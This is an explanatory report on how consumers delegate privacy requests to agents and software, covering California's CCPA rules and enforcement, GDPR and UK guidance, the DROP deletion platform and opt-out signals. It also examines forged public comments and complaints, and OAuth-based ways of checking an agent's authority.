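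In November the vehicle maker Polaris agreed to pay a fine of $910,986. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, explains that Polaris emailed consumers who opted out and warned that it would cancel their opt-out if they didn't reply within ten days. Like Ford, Polaris already had the information it needed. The fine also covers trackers that kept sending data after people had opted out, so it doesn't show what the email check alone would have cost.

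The same month, the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million, partly for "unnecessary friction" in its opt-out process, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The announcement doesn't describe the friction, and the other allegations are about browser signals. Of these cases, only Honda's clearly involved authorized agents.

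In March 2026 CalPrivacy invited comments on friction in privacy requests, which gave businesses a chance to argue that the rules are too strict or too vague. The invitation gave verifying identity and receiving requests from authorized agents as examples of what businesses might find difficult. Comments closed on April 6, and CalPrivacy's *Reducing friction in the exercise of privacy rights* describes the agency as still exploring whether it needs new rules. The agency moved faster on opt-out signals. *CalPrivacy begins formal rulemaking update on Calif. opt-out preference signals* (Swift, 2026) reports that the board voted in August to begin formal rulemaking on them. A draft followed in October. There seems to be no comparable proposal yet on what agents have to prove.

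### Europe and the United Kingdom

The GDPR applies the same rule to requests for a copy, a deletion or an objection. If a company has reasonable doubts about who is making the request, it may ask for the information it needs to confirm the person's identity. The check has to be proportionate, which often leads to a result similar to sorting requests by type, but the company is less certain in advance about what it may ask.

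The GDPR also leaves the proof of a representative's authority largely to national law, so a German court could allow a company to insist on an original document. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 01/2022* on the right of access, a company that receives a request through an online portal has to deal with it promptly and make sure that the portal really acts for the person. The company doesn't have to send the data to the portal. If the portal's security seems inadequate, for example, it can use its own procedure to deliver the data to the person.

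Under the UK Information Commissioner's guidance on access requests, a portal making a request for someone has to provide evidence of its authority when it makes the request, and a reference to its own terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. A company doesn't have to pay a fee or register with the portal to read or answer a request. If the company has no evidence of authority, it doesn't have to respond to the portal. But if it can contact the person, it should ask whether they want to make the request.

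For access requests, this is close to California's section 7063. The main addition is that a company may send the data straight to the person. That would have stopped Pavur if the companies had used an address they already held. But it makes a filing service less useful, since Ana would have to pass the data on before her software could work with it. The extra step seems worth it for a medical or financial file.

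The difference is sharper for opt-outs. A British company follows its regulator's advice when it checks with the person before releasing her data, but Honda paid a fine in California for making the same check before honoring opt-outs sent by agents.

### Ana's opt-outs and her insurance file

Ana's 200 opt-outs need little proof. If her software sends them in her name, each company may ask for the details it needs to find her in its records, but it may not ask for a photo of her with her driver's license or require her to click on a confirmation email. If a filing service sends them as her authorized agent, it should attach her signed permission. Either way, the companies have at most 15 business days to stop selling and sharing her data.

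Ana did not allow the software to disclose her date of birth. Suppose one company says it can't find her without it. The company may ask for her date of birth if it really needs it, but the software still has no authority to disclose it. The software should stop and ask Ana, and leave that opt-out unfinished if she refuses.

Ana's request for the insurer's file is mostly outside these rules. Insurers have to follow California's privacy act only for data that the state's insurance code doesn't cover, such as the browsing history of a website visitor who never applied for a policy. In one of the regulations' examples, the act does not apply to information a woman gives her insurer for a claim after a fire at her home. It wouldn't apply to Ana's claim file either. Other laws give her access to the file, and if the company is a health insurer, federal privacy rules require it to verify the identity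 and authority of anyone it doesn't know who asks for her records. Software that sends the insurer a standard letter citing section 7063 would be relying on the wrong law.

If Ana wanted her file from a supermarket instead, section 7063 would apply. A filing service would send the supermarket her signed permission, and the supermarket could then email her to ask whether she had given it. Ana should answer that email herself. If software with access to her inbox clicked the confirmation link for her, the supermarket would record a confirmation that she never gave.

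## How well do privacy requests through agents and public channels work?

Privacy requests sent through an authorized agent often succeed, but the agent must do much of the work by hand. Most published totals count requests sent, not data deleted. California also has two channels that need little or no help from an agent. One is a browser setting that opts a person out at the sites she visits. The other is a state platform that sends a single deletion request to more than 650 data brokers. These are companies that sell data about people who didn't give it to them directly. Both channels avoid much of the argument over proof, but each covers only some of the companies that hold a person's data.

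### Opt-outs sent by hand

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and advocates for consumers, ran an early test in 2020, the first year of California's privacy act. It asked 1,079 of its California members for permission to opt them out of the sale of their data. The 124 who enrolled confirmed an email address and a phone number and signed a permission letter. Staff then sent ten opt-out requests, with the signed letters attached, to each of 21 well-known brands and data brokers.

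Twelve companies eventually confirmed that they had stopped selling at least some data for all ten people. Five answered that they didn't sell data, three never confirmed all ten opt-outs, and one asked for information that Consumer Reports hadn't collected. Companies confirmed 121 of the 210 requests. Those that replied took seven business days on average, within the 15 the law allows.

An ordinary agent would probably have done worse, because Consumer Reports had written to the companies a month earlier to ask how they wanted to receive requests, and ten had answered. But companies didn't have to tell an agent that they had honored an opt-out, so the count may miss some successes. The data broker Acxiom, for example, did not report that it had processed the mailed requests until it saw a draft of the study. The study also did not test whether companies that confirmed an opt-out had stopped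 selling the person's data.

Requests failed mostly because companies' forms and staff were not prepared for agents, and seldom because of disputes about authority. The form at Acxiom, a data company, only had options for filing for oneself, for someone under the filer's guardianship or power of attorney, or for a dead relative. None of these fitted an agent with a signed permission letter, and the link for agents led back to the same form. LiveRamp, another data company, responded to an opt-out request by saying it had started an access request, then sent the agent to a portal with a broken sign-in page. Customer service staff often couldn't explain what an agent should do. Acxiom and LiveRamp repaired their forms after Consumer Reports contacted them.

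Consumer Reports got around Acxiom's form by using the post. A software agent that only fills in web forms might have ticked "myself" and continued, but that answer would be false if a company were filing for Ana.

### Access requests and short deadlines

In fall 2021 Consumer Reports tested requests for a copy of personal data, which require more proof, by sending 204 of them to 21 companies on behalf of 104 consumers. Consumer Reports' *On Authorized Agents* gives no overall success rate but describes the obstacles.

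One problem was that some companies gave consumers little time to verify their identity. A telecommunications company gave them 24 hours to confirm their phone number and email address and upload an identity document. An information broker gave them 30 minutes after the agent submitted the request. Consumers who missed the deadline usually had to start again. Half an hour may be enough for someone who has just submitted a request herself, but an agent may submit it days after she asked, while she is at work or asleep. Consumer Reports recommended giving consumers at least five business days.

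Fifteen of the consumers had signed a power of attorney in front of two adult witnesses, which should have spared them these checks. At least two companies checked anyway, so the power of attorney sometimes worked hardly better than a simple signed statement. A data broker asked for an email verification and an "authentication exam". A genealogy company asked two people for their California identity cards, though it seemed to back down when Consumer Reports cited the rule.

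Companies also disagreed about who should get the data. Some sent it to the consumer by default and others to the agent, and one identity management company would send it only to the agent. Consumer Reports had asked for delivery to the consumer, so the study can't show how often an agent could have collected the data itself. Software would need to collect Ana's file to analyze it for her.

These studies are about five years old and the rules have changed since, but some of the same complaints persist. Schwartz and Brookman (2026), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, told California's privacy agency that some businesses still refuse to communicate with agents. Others send agents status updates that don't identify the consumer, so the agent can't tell whether a company ignored a request or answered the consumer directly. They also report that 30% of the 120 businesses in an audit required people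 to verify themselves before opting out, which the rules forbid. Consumer Reports had not yet published the audit when it filed the comments, and it had an interest in the result because it was running an agent service.

The comments were among more than 40 that the agency received on friction in privacy requests. The commenters disagreed about how businesses should receive agents' requests and what businesses should verify, according to a staff presentation for the agency's board in November 2026. CalPrivacy staff recommended explicitly banning several obstacles, such as making consumers pass multiple tests to prove they are not robots. They also recommended barring businesses from blocking or slowing down requests from an email or internet address unless certain conditions are met. That could help filing services considerably, because they may send thousands of requests from a few addresses.

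### Permission Slip and paid removal services

Consumer Reports turned its experiments into a free app, Permission Slip, in 2022. According to Consumer Reports' *How does Permission Slip work?*, new users verified an email address and phone number and signed an agreement authorizing the organization to act for them. The app then asked companies to delete the user's data or stop selling it.

The app's use shows that many people will delegate privacy requests if it takes only a few taps. Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip's Next Chapter with DeleteMe* puts the total at nearly 5 million requests. Schwartz and Brookman's April 2026 comments say only "more than 2 million", so the two figures may count different things. Neither figure shows how many requests companies honored. Some businesses evidently ignored agent requests, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made unprocessed ones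 part of an investigation into mobile apps. According to Consumer Reports, these included requests from Permission Slip.

In 2026 Consumer Reports began transferring the app to DeleteMe, a company that removes personal information from the internet, and expected to finish by July. It told users the change should be seamless. But an agreement that authorizes Consumer Reports may not authorize DeleteMe unless its terms allow a transfer. A company that receives a request after the handover could reasonably ask which of the two the consumer authorized.

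Paid removal services have a mixed record. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven of them, including DeleteMe, on people-search sites, which sell profiles with a person's address, phone number and relatives. Together the services removed about 35% of the volunteers' profiles within four months. Opting out by hand removed about 70%, and the two best services came close to that. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, a 2025 study by Jiahui He and colleagues, tested four services, which removed about 48% of the records they identified. Participants recognized only about 41% of the identified records as their own. This low accuracy is more worrying than the removal rate, because a service that mistakes a stranger's record for Ana's may ask a broker to delete the stranger's data.

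### What an opt-out signal can reach

An opt-out signal is a message that a browser or device sends to every site its user visits, telling the site not to sell or share the user's data. The most common one, Global Privacy Control, which Consumer Reports helped found, has more than 50 million users a month, according to Schwartz and Brookman.

In California, a business that sells or shares personal data must treat a recognized signal as a valid opt-out. It cannot require anything more, such as signed permission or the identity of an agent.

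What an opt-out signal covers depends on what the business can connect to the browser. CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) illustrates this with invented customers. Caleb visits a site without logging in, and the business can't link his browser to his account, so it has to stop selling the data tied to that browser, but the opt-out doesn't cover his account. Noelle is logged in, so the business has to apply her opt-out to her account as well, including any data it sells offline. If a known customer later visits from a device that sends no signal, the business must not treat the missing signal as consent to resume selling.

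One logged-in visit can therefore replace an opt-out letter. Ana could switch on the signal and visit the websites of the companies on her list, logging in where she has an account. Software could make the visits for her, but if it used a browser on its provider's servers and didn't log in, the opt-out would apply to that browser and not to the data from Ana's own laptop.

A signal can't request a copy, correction or deletion of data, and it isn't much use against data brokers because people rarely visit their websites. Fahs and Mahoney, in *Authorized Agents*, give these gaps as the main reason consumers still need agents. The signal also doesn't recall data that a company has already sold.

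If an opt-out signal would end a customer's membership in a loyalty program that depends on selling her data, the business may ask her to confirm that she wants to leave. If she doesn't confirm, it may ignore the signal for that program. Schwartz and Brookman warn that many sites have begun to respond to signals with pop-ups, which could bring back the tiresome consent requests that the signal was meant to end. In a joint study with Wesleyan University, Consumer Reports looked at 40 online retailers and found that many appeared to ignore the signals altogether.

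Far more people will soon have access to the setting, because California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browser developers to offer it from January 1, 2027. People will presumably still have to turn it on. Schwartz and Brookman expect the law to lead to new signals, and want the agency to keep an official list of those that businesses must honor, as Colorado does.

On December 4, CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal rulemaking on signals, with comments due by January 20, 2027. The proposal would name Global Privacy Control in the regulations and require businesses to honor a signal before they load any technology that tracks visitors in order to sell or share their data. Otherwise, a tracker may send the data away before the site reads the signal.

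### How one request reaches 650 brokers

California's Delete Act of 2023 deals with the companies that signals mostly miss. It required the privacy agency to build the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which opened to consumers on January 1, 2026. Brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. A request goes through these steps:

1. The consumer proves that she lives in California through the Identity Gateway, a system run by the state's Department of Technology. DROP stores only the result.
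2. She enters details that brokers may hold, such as her name, date of birth, zip code, email address and phone number. She can add identifiers for her phone, television and car.
3. DROP *hashes* the details, which means that it turns each one into a scrambled code.
4. Every registered broker downloads the lists of codes at least once every 45 calendar days.
5. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches.
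6. If it finds a match, it deletes the person's data, apart from exempt data, and tells its contractors to do the same. It also has to check newly acquired records against the lists before selling them.
7. The broker reports the outcome, and the consumer can look it up with a code called a DROP ID. A result can take up to 90 days to appear.

Hashing lets a broker compare two lists without seeing the details of people it has no record of. An email address always produces the same code, but changing one character produces a different code. If a broker has misspelled Ana's name or holds only an old phone number, that detail won't match, so adding more details improves her chances of a match.

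Hashing is weaker protection for phone numbers than it sounds, because a broker could hash all ten billion or so possible ten-digit numbers and match the results to the codes on its list. To protect her phone number, Ana therefore relies as much on the regulations as on hashing. The regulations forbid brokers to use the details for anything except complying with the Delete Act.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the possible results of a deletion request. Besides "record deleted" and "pending", a consumer may see "record exempted", which means the law lets the broker keep the data, for example because she gave it to the company directly or it came from a public record. "Record opted out of sale" means her details matched several people, so the broker may keep the data but not sell or share it. "Record not found" can mean that the broker has nothing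 on her or that it has a record that didn't match what she entered.

### The first results

Sign-ups have grown quickly since the summer. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) announced more than 300,000 at the start of June. Rosemblat and Andrusov's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (2026) counted more than 345,000 requests by July 15. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported more than 550,000 by the beginning of October, which is only about 1.4% of the state's population.

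The same FAQ reports that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of consumers, and that at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. These figures are preliminary because CalPrivacy published the FAQ on October 6, about two months after brokers had to begin processing, although the FAQ describes them as results from the first three months.

The figures also come from the brokers themselves. In June 2026, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers comply, but The Markup has apparently not published results yet. The Delete Act provides for independent audits later. Until then, the figures are good evidence that brokers are processing the lists but weaker evidence that they have deleted the data.

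Even so, DROP compares well with what an agent could do by hand. Consumer Reports staff had to find the right form or address for each of 21 companies. A DROP request takes less than ten minutes, according to the agency, and most people who made one got deletions from at least 100 brokers.

Brokers also have a strong reason to comply. A broker that fails to process a deletion request may owe $200 per request per day, according to *DROP Is Now Live*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.

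### The dispute over agents

The Delete Act lets an authorized agent help with a deletion request. When CalPrivacy published draft rules in April 2025, many commenters objected that nobody would check whether the agent had permission. *FSOR Appendix A*, which contains CalPrivacy's replies, doesn't name the commenters, but most of these objections supported the data brokers' position.

The draft did not require agents to prove they had the consumer's permission, and it barred brokers from contacting the consumer to check. One commenter warned that anyone could claim to be an agent and upload the entire California white pages. Others thought a broker might send false deletion requests to harm its competitors, or that someone might remove voters from databases because of their opinions. Commenters asked that brokers be allowed to make the same checks that businesses can already make when an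 agent requests a deletion under the privacy act.

The commenters also cited the text of the Delete Act, which requires the platform to let brokers "determine whether an individual has submitted a verifiable consumer request". They took this to mean that brokers may do the verifying.

The agency disagreed. It argued that the request has to be verifiable, but that the law doesn't require each broker to verify it, and DROP can verify it once for all of them. If hundreds of brokers could each write to the consumer, the single request that the act provides for would turn into hundreds of confirmations. The agency also argued that a wrong deletion does less harm here than under the privacy act, because people never chose to give brokers this data and don't expect to find it there.

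This seems the better reading. The state checks a consumer's residency before any request on the platform reaches a broker, so the broker can determine that the request is verified. The commenters' practical worry was more serious, and the agency changed the rules in response.

CalPrivacy's *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the final rules require consumers to have their residency verified, whereas the draft said only that they "may be required" to. An agent may help only after the consumer has passed the check. That largely rules out the white pages attack, because every person in the directory would first have to go through the state's system. The agency wanted to assure brokers that each request comes from a Californian, and it reasoned that the consumer would knowingly take part.

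The agency also tightened the matching rule. The draft would have required a broker to act if more than half of the details matched, so two people with the same name and address, such as a father and son, could both have been opted out when only one had asked. The final rules require a 100% match. This causes more missed records, because a single typing error can now prevent a match.

Neither change shows that the consumer allowed this particular agent to act. The residency check shows that she took part at the start. She or the agent must then enter the agent's name, email address and any trade name in her account, and the agent may not cancel her request unless she expressly tells it to. These rules create a record of who helped but don't require anyone to produce a signed permission.

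Some commenters wanted a separate portal where an agent could submit requests for many people, because working through each consumer's account would mean sharing login details. The agency replied that DROP currently has no such portal and that its rules already protect account credentials, but the rule it cited applies to data brokers' accounts. The agency's FAQ now tells consumers never to share their DROP ID, because anyone who has it can review and edit the request. An agent would need that ID to add a new email address or check on the brokers' progress. Consumers who follow the agency's advice therefore can't delegate those tasks, even though the rules permit agents.

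Software that helps Ana in her own browser fits this design better than a filing service does. She can complete the residency check herself, let the software fill in the form, and read it before submitting it. If the software is only her tool, she presumably has no authorized agent to name.

### What a single check gains and loses

A central check seems clearly better than hundreds of separate ones for deletion by data brokers. Ana proves her residency to one state system and doesn't have to send identity documents to companies that trade in personal data. Brokers can't use verification to wear her down. The design also limits the volume problem, because brokers compare lists by computer instead of reading letters. Ana's first request stays in force, so a software agent gains nothing by filing again every week.

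The main drawback is that mistakes spread further. An impostor who passes the check once can have someone's data deleted by every broker that finds a match, and a broker that notices something odd may not ask the consumer about it. A consumer who fails the residency check can request a review, but she can't send her request through DROP in the meantime. In July, 19% of the feedback users had sent was about verification, though Rosemblat and Andrusov don't say how much of it was critical. Verification is also the one step where the rules don't provide for an agent, so a person who struggles with online identity checks can't hand over the step she needs help with.

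These losses are tolerable because a wrong deletion by a data broker usually does limited harm. The same design would be much riskier for access requests, because an identity thief who fooled one system could get copies of a person's data from 650 companies.

DROP also replaces only some of Ana's 200 opt-outs. It covers the data brokers on her list, but a shop can keep the data she gave it herself, and a company that isn't a broker doesn't receive the request. She still needs the browser signal or individual requests for those companies.

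One of the agency's arguments will soon be weaker. It told the objectors that different checks made sense because the privacy act's deletion right covered data that a business had collected from the consumer, while the Delete Act covered data from elsewhere. But CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) announced a new law that extends the privacy act's right to data obtained from third parties, starting on January 1, 2027. If Ana then uses a filing service to delete data that a shop has bought about her, the shop will be able to ask for her signed permission and confirm it with her. The broker that sold the shop the same data can do neither when her request comes through DROP. The agency can still argue that wrongly deleting such data does little harm, but that would also be a reason for the shop to ask for less proof.

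## What happens when filings carry names without consent?

A recipient that never contacts the person named in a filing is unlikely to notice that the person didn't authorize it. Comments to a US federal regulator have carried names without consent, and emails to a Californian regulator and complaints to British car lenders probably have too. Investigators established that most of the federal comments were fake, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of the emails or complaints were unauthorized.

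### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster speeds. US agencies have to consider public comments before they change a rule, and the FCC received more than 22 million. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general that Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

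About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that the broadband industry paid for. The industry's group, Broadband for America, ran it through lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. These companies used gift cards and sweepstakes entries to attract people to their websites, where visitors could join the campaign. But according to James's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), nearly all of the companies "simply fabricated consumers' responses".

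Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* explains that 8.5 million comments against net neutrality attributed invented opinions to real people, using their names and personal details without their knowledge or consent. Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC* notes that there were also fake comments in favor of net neutrality. A 19-year-old student used software to send most of those under invented names.

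People discovered the forgeries because the FCC publishes comments online, where some found their own names, including US senators Jeff Merkley and Pat Toomey. But the full count did not come out until May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal.

The broadband companies escaped punishment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that James's office found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they had not broken New York law. Three lead generators settled in 2021 for about $4.4 million in total, and three more settled in 2023 for $615,000. Together, the settlements come to about 60 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments, which had cost the industry about 50 cents each.

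### The emails against Southern California's air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have phased down gas heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most of its agenda items get fewer than ten comments.

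The emails came through CiviClick, an advocacy software company hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not say who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. If so, about 4% of them would have had to send a message. A real campaign might achieve that rate, so the number of emails alone is not evidence of forgery.

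The district's staff became suspicious for other reasons. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Many emails also came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address shows who sent the emails, but it doesn't prove that the people named hadn't consented, because a person can authorize a company to send an email for them, just as Ana can authorize a filing service.

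Staff then contacted 172 of the people named, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied sending anything.

CiviClick denies sending emails without consent. It also denies using AI in this campaign, although it advertises AI tools for personalizing messages. In March 2026, 22 elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No sanction seems to have followed so far.

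The evidence of forgery is somewhat better in the Bay Area. At least ten people there told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the emails in their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent at least 85 of the messages. Staff at the local air district later recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year.

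The emails' effect in either place is hard to determine. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the 20,000 emails almost certainly influenced the Southern California vote. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

### Motor-finance complaints in the United Kingdom

Many British car buyers may be owed compensation because lenders paid commissions to car dealers without properly telling the buyers. They can complain to the lender for free. Many use a claims management company or a law firm instead, which may take more than 30% of any compensation.

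Some of these customers have several representatives for one claim. In February 2026 the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees law firms in England and Wales, said they had seen clients with up to four representatives. Each firm might charge a fee for ending its contract. The lender may not know whom to answer, which delays the claim.

Other customers may never have agreed to any representative. According to the FCA's *Consumers warned about misleading car finance 'money tips' claims ads*, when people clicked on a "free compensation checker" on social media, firms reportedly signed them up without their knowledge. The FCA is also investigating Consultation Claims Limited over sign-ups between April and December 2025. Some people allege their signatures were forged, but the FCA has not announced any findings.

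Lenders identified some of the duplicates, but did not always tell the customers or the firms promptly, according to a letter to lenders, FCA's *Motor Finance Commission Complaints* (2026). The two regulators' February statement doesn't estimate how many complaints lacked authority. It does list the sanctions so far:

- The Solicitors Regulation Authority had 89 open investigations into 71 law firms that handle large numbers of consumer claims, and had closed seven firms.
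- Four claims companies had agreed to stop taking on clients or to change how they did so.
- Claims firms had withdrawn or removed more than 800 misleading advertisements.

These investigations cover several kinds of misconduct, so they are not a count of forged authorities.

Motor-finance claims firms have a strong incentive to sign people up quickly. An FCA review in December 2026 found that they had access to funding worth 59 times their annual revenue on average, which rewards high volumes of claims (Crowdfund Insider, *Rapid Growth Exposes Weaknesses And Significant Poor Practices*, 2026). They also spent 18 times as much on marketing as on staff (Wraight, *FCA finds motor finance claims firms outspend staffing 18 times on marketing*, 2026). A firm with few staff is unlikely to check carefully whether each client understood the agreement.

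### Why the false names got through

Most filings require little more than a name and address, which are cheap and which lead generators and advocacy companies already hold in bulk. The broadband industry paid about 50 cents for each comment that included a real person's details, and most of that was probably for marketing that never took place.

Recipients rarely ask the people named whether they consented. The FCC accepted comments without confirming them, and the Southern California district waited until after the vote to contact fewer than 1% of the people named as senders. Asking takes staff time, and an agency that questions thousands of citizens about their opinions may appear to be intimidating them.

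A company can also present as consent a box that someone ticked while entering a sweepstakes or checking whether they were owed money, and it can produce a record of the click. But if it hid the agreement behind the prize or the "checker", it can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the person wanted it to act, as US law requires for actual authority. The recipient sees only the finished filing, so it can't tell whether the person knew what they were agreeing to.

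People can file under other names without AI, as they did in the 2017 campaign, before chatbots could write convincing letters. AI makes the forgeries harder to spot because it can word each message differently. When a thousand letters are identical, readers can at least tell that somebody organized them.

### What a random sample can detect

Checking a sample takes much less work than contacting everyone. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 submissions, of which 5%, or 1,000, are forged. It picks 50 at random and asks the people named whether they authorized the submissions. Assume everyone answers truthfully.

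Each submission has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 50 are genuine is about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. The agency therefore has a 92% chance of finding at least one forgery with 50 answers, and a 99% chance with 90. The total number of submissions hardly matters, so 50 answers would have worked about as well on the FCC's 22 million comments.

A sample of 50 is less likely to catch forgeries when they are rare. If only 1% of the submissions are forged, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40%. Even if all 50 people confirm their submissions, the agency can't rule out forgeries in up to about 6% of the batch, or some 1,200 submissions.

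Non-response reduces the chance of detecting forged names far more. In Southern California, about 3% of the people contacted replied. At that rate, 50 messages would bring one or two answers, and the chance of hearing from at least one person whose name had been forged would drop from 92% to about 7%. The agency would have to contact around 1,700 people to get 50 answers.

Contacting more people doesn't help if those who answer differ from those who don't. Someone whose name was forged may be angry and more likely to reply, or may never get the message because the forger invented the email address. In Southern California, three of the 172 people contacted denied sending a message, two confirmed, and 167 didn't reply. The share of the 172 emails that were unauthorized could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had consented, to 99%, if none of them had. The district was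 right to say that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

Some people who consented will also have forgotten. If 2% of genuine senders wrongly deny having sent anything, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one denial even when everyone in the batch consented. One denial is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not enough to reject the batch.

A better check would be to call and write to a sample of the named people soon after the filing, and to require the organizer to produce its consent record for each of them. The organizer then couldn't use a low response rate as an excuse, and the agency could compare the records with what people say. A sample still doesn't identify the forgeries outside it. An agency can give less weight to the number of comments and still consider their arguments. But a lender has to decide each complaint individually, so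 a sample mainly helps it learn which claims firms to distrust.

### Confirmation messages and signed authority

Confirmation messages go to every person named, not just a sample. As with access requests, this check fails if the email address came from the filing itself. Requiring confirmation also excludes people who consented but don't respond. If the Southern California district had discarded every email in its sample that nobody confirmed, it would have kept two out of 172. People would probably respond more often if the message arrived minutes after they acted. The district is considering a secure portal for comments, which could include this step.

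Notifying people may often work better than asking them to confirm. They receive a copy of the filing and can object, but it stands if they do nothing. The FCA recommends something similar in its letter to lenders. A lender that finds several representatives should write to all of them, copy in the customer, and ask the customer to decide only if it is still unclear who is acting. Notification protects customers who ignore their mail, although it won't stop a forgery if the victim ignores the notice.

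Publishing the names is an easier way to notify people. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets Southern Californians search many of the emails for their own names. The tool helps only people who think to look, and publishing the emails also exposes the names and opinions of people who did write.

The British regulators also expect representatives to confirm the client's authority for each claim, which addresses contracts that let a firm look for further claims and pursue them without asking again. But four firms can each hold a genuine signature from the same client. Some firms' documents say they replace all earlier instructions, and the regulators say firms shouldn't rely on such a clause unless they asked about other representatives. A signature can also be forged. Cryptographic proof would make forgery harder, but it wouldn't show that the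 person understood what they were agreeing to.

California bars businesses from asking consumers to confirm opt-outs that an agent submits, though this is the check most likely to expose a forged signature. The ban is tolerable for opt-outs but would be a poor rule for insurance appeals.

### Penalties for the organizer

Checks by recipients cost money and inconvenience honest filers, whereas penalties fall on the people who arranged the forgery. But penalties work only if those people can be held liable, and the broadband companies avoided punishment because they had left the details to contractors.

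California has since passed two laws on the subject. One, signed in July 2026, bars organizations that employ lobbyists from sending messages to state officials in a real person's name without consent, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026). The ban already applied to lobbyists and lobbying firms. It may not cover messages to a regional air district, whose officials don't work for the state.

The second law, signed in September, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person submitted something to a government agency. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) doesn't cover someone who forges names with an ordinary mailing program, so if CiviClick's denial that it used AI is true, the ban would not apply to a campaign like the one in Southern California even if the names were false. Because the ban applies only to people who act knowingly, a client that asks its contractor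 no questions can say it didn't know. The section also sets no penalty of its own.

A stricter rule would make the organizer keep proof of consent for every name and pay a penalty for each one it can't prove, even if it didn't know consent was missing. Honest campaigns could comply fairly easily, since their software already records who clicked and what the page said. The size of the penalty would matter too. At $10 a name, the penalty for the 8.5 million fake comments of 2017 would have been $85 million, about twenty times what the industry spent on the campaign.

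## How can an agent's authority be checked by machine?

A machine can already check that the holder of a known account approved specific actions by a specific software agent, and that the approval is still current. But few recipients of legal filings support these checks, and most software agents log in as the person they work for.

### When software logs in as the user

A software agent that logs in to the insurer's website with Ana's password looks like Ana to the insurer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, says that agents often can't be told apart from their users, and that the recipient's logs record what they do as the user's own actions. If Ana later denies having asked for an appeal, the insurer's logs won't show whether she or the software filed it.

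Agents that operate a browser are the hardest to tell apart from people, because they click through the same pages and bypass the permission checks that websites apply to other software. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would have these agents sign their web requests. A site that blocks bots could then let through an agent from a company it trusts. But the signature identifies only the company that runs the agent, so it wouldn't show the site what Ana allowed.

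Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, also points out that an application with a user's password can reach far more of the account than it needs. The user can't shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A thief who breaks into any of these applications gets the password.

### How OAuth replaces the password

OAuth, the standard that Hardt's document defines, gives the application a *token* instead of the password. A token is a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. People who have let one app read their calendar in another have probably used OAuth. If Ana's insurer supported it, her software could get access to her claims like this:

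1. The software sends Ana's browser to the insurer's login page, with a note of the access it wants.
2. Ana logs in there, so the software never sees her password. The page shows her what the software has asked for, and she approves it.
3. The insurer's login server sends a short code back to the software through her browser.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software presents the token with each request, and the insurer's claims server checks it before it answers.

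The access token might let the software read claims but not file appeals, and it usually expires quickly. To follow a standing instruction, the software would need a second token from the login server, which it can use to get new access tokens while Ana is away.

OAuth was designed for getting into accounts, which limits its use for filings. Ana has an account with her insurer, but probably not with most of the 200 companies on her opt-out list or with the regulator she might complain to. Without an account, she can't log in to approve anything. The recipient also decides which permissions exist. If the insurer offers only "full access to my claims", Ana can't limit the software to one claim.

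### Naming both the user and the agent

An OAuth token can leave the service that receives it unsure who is acting. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish two arrangements in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In *impersonation*, the software's token makes it indistinguishable from the person it acts for, within the limits the token sets. In *delegation*, the software keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for that person.

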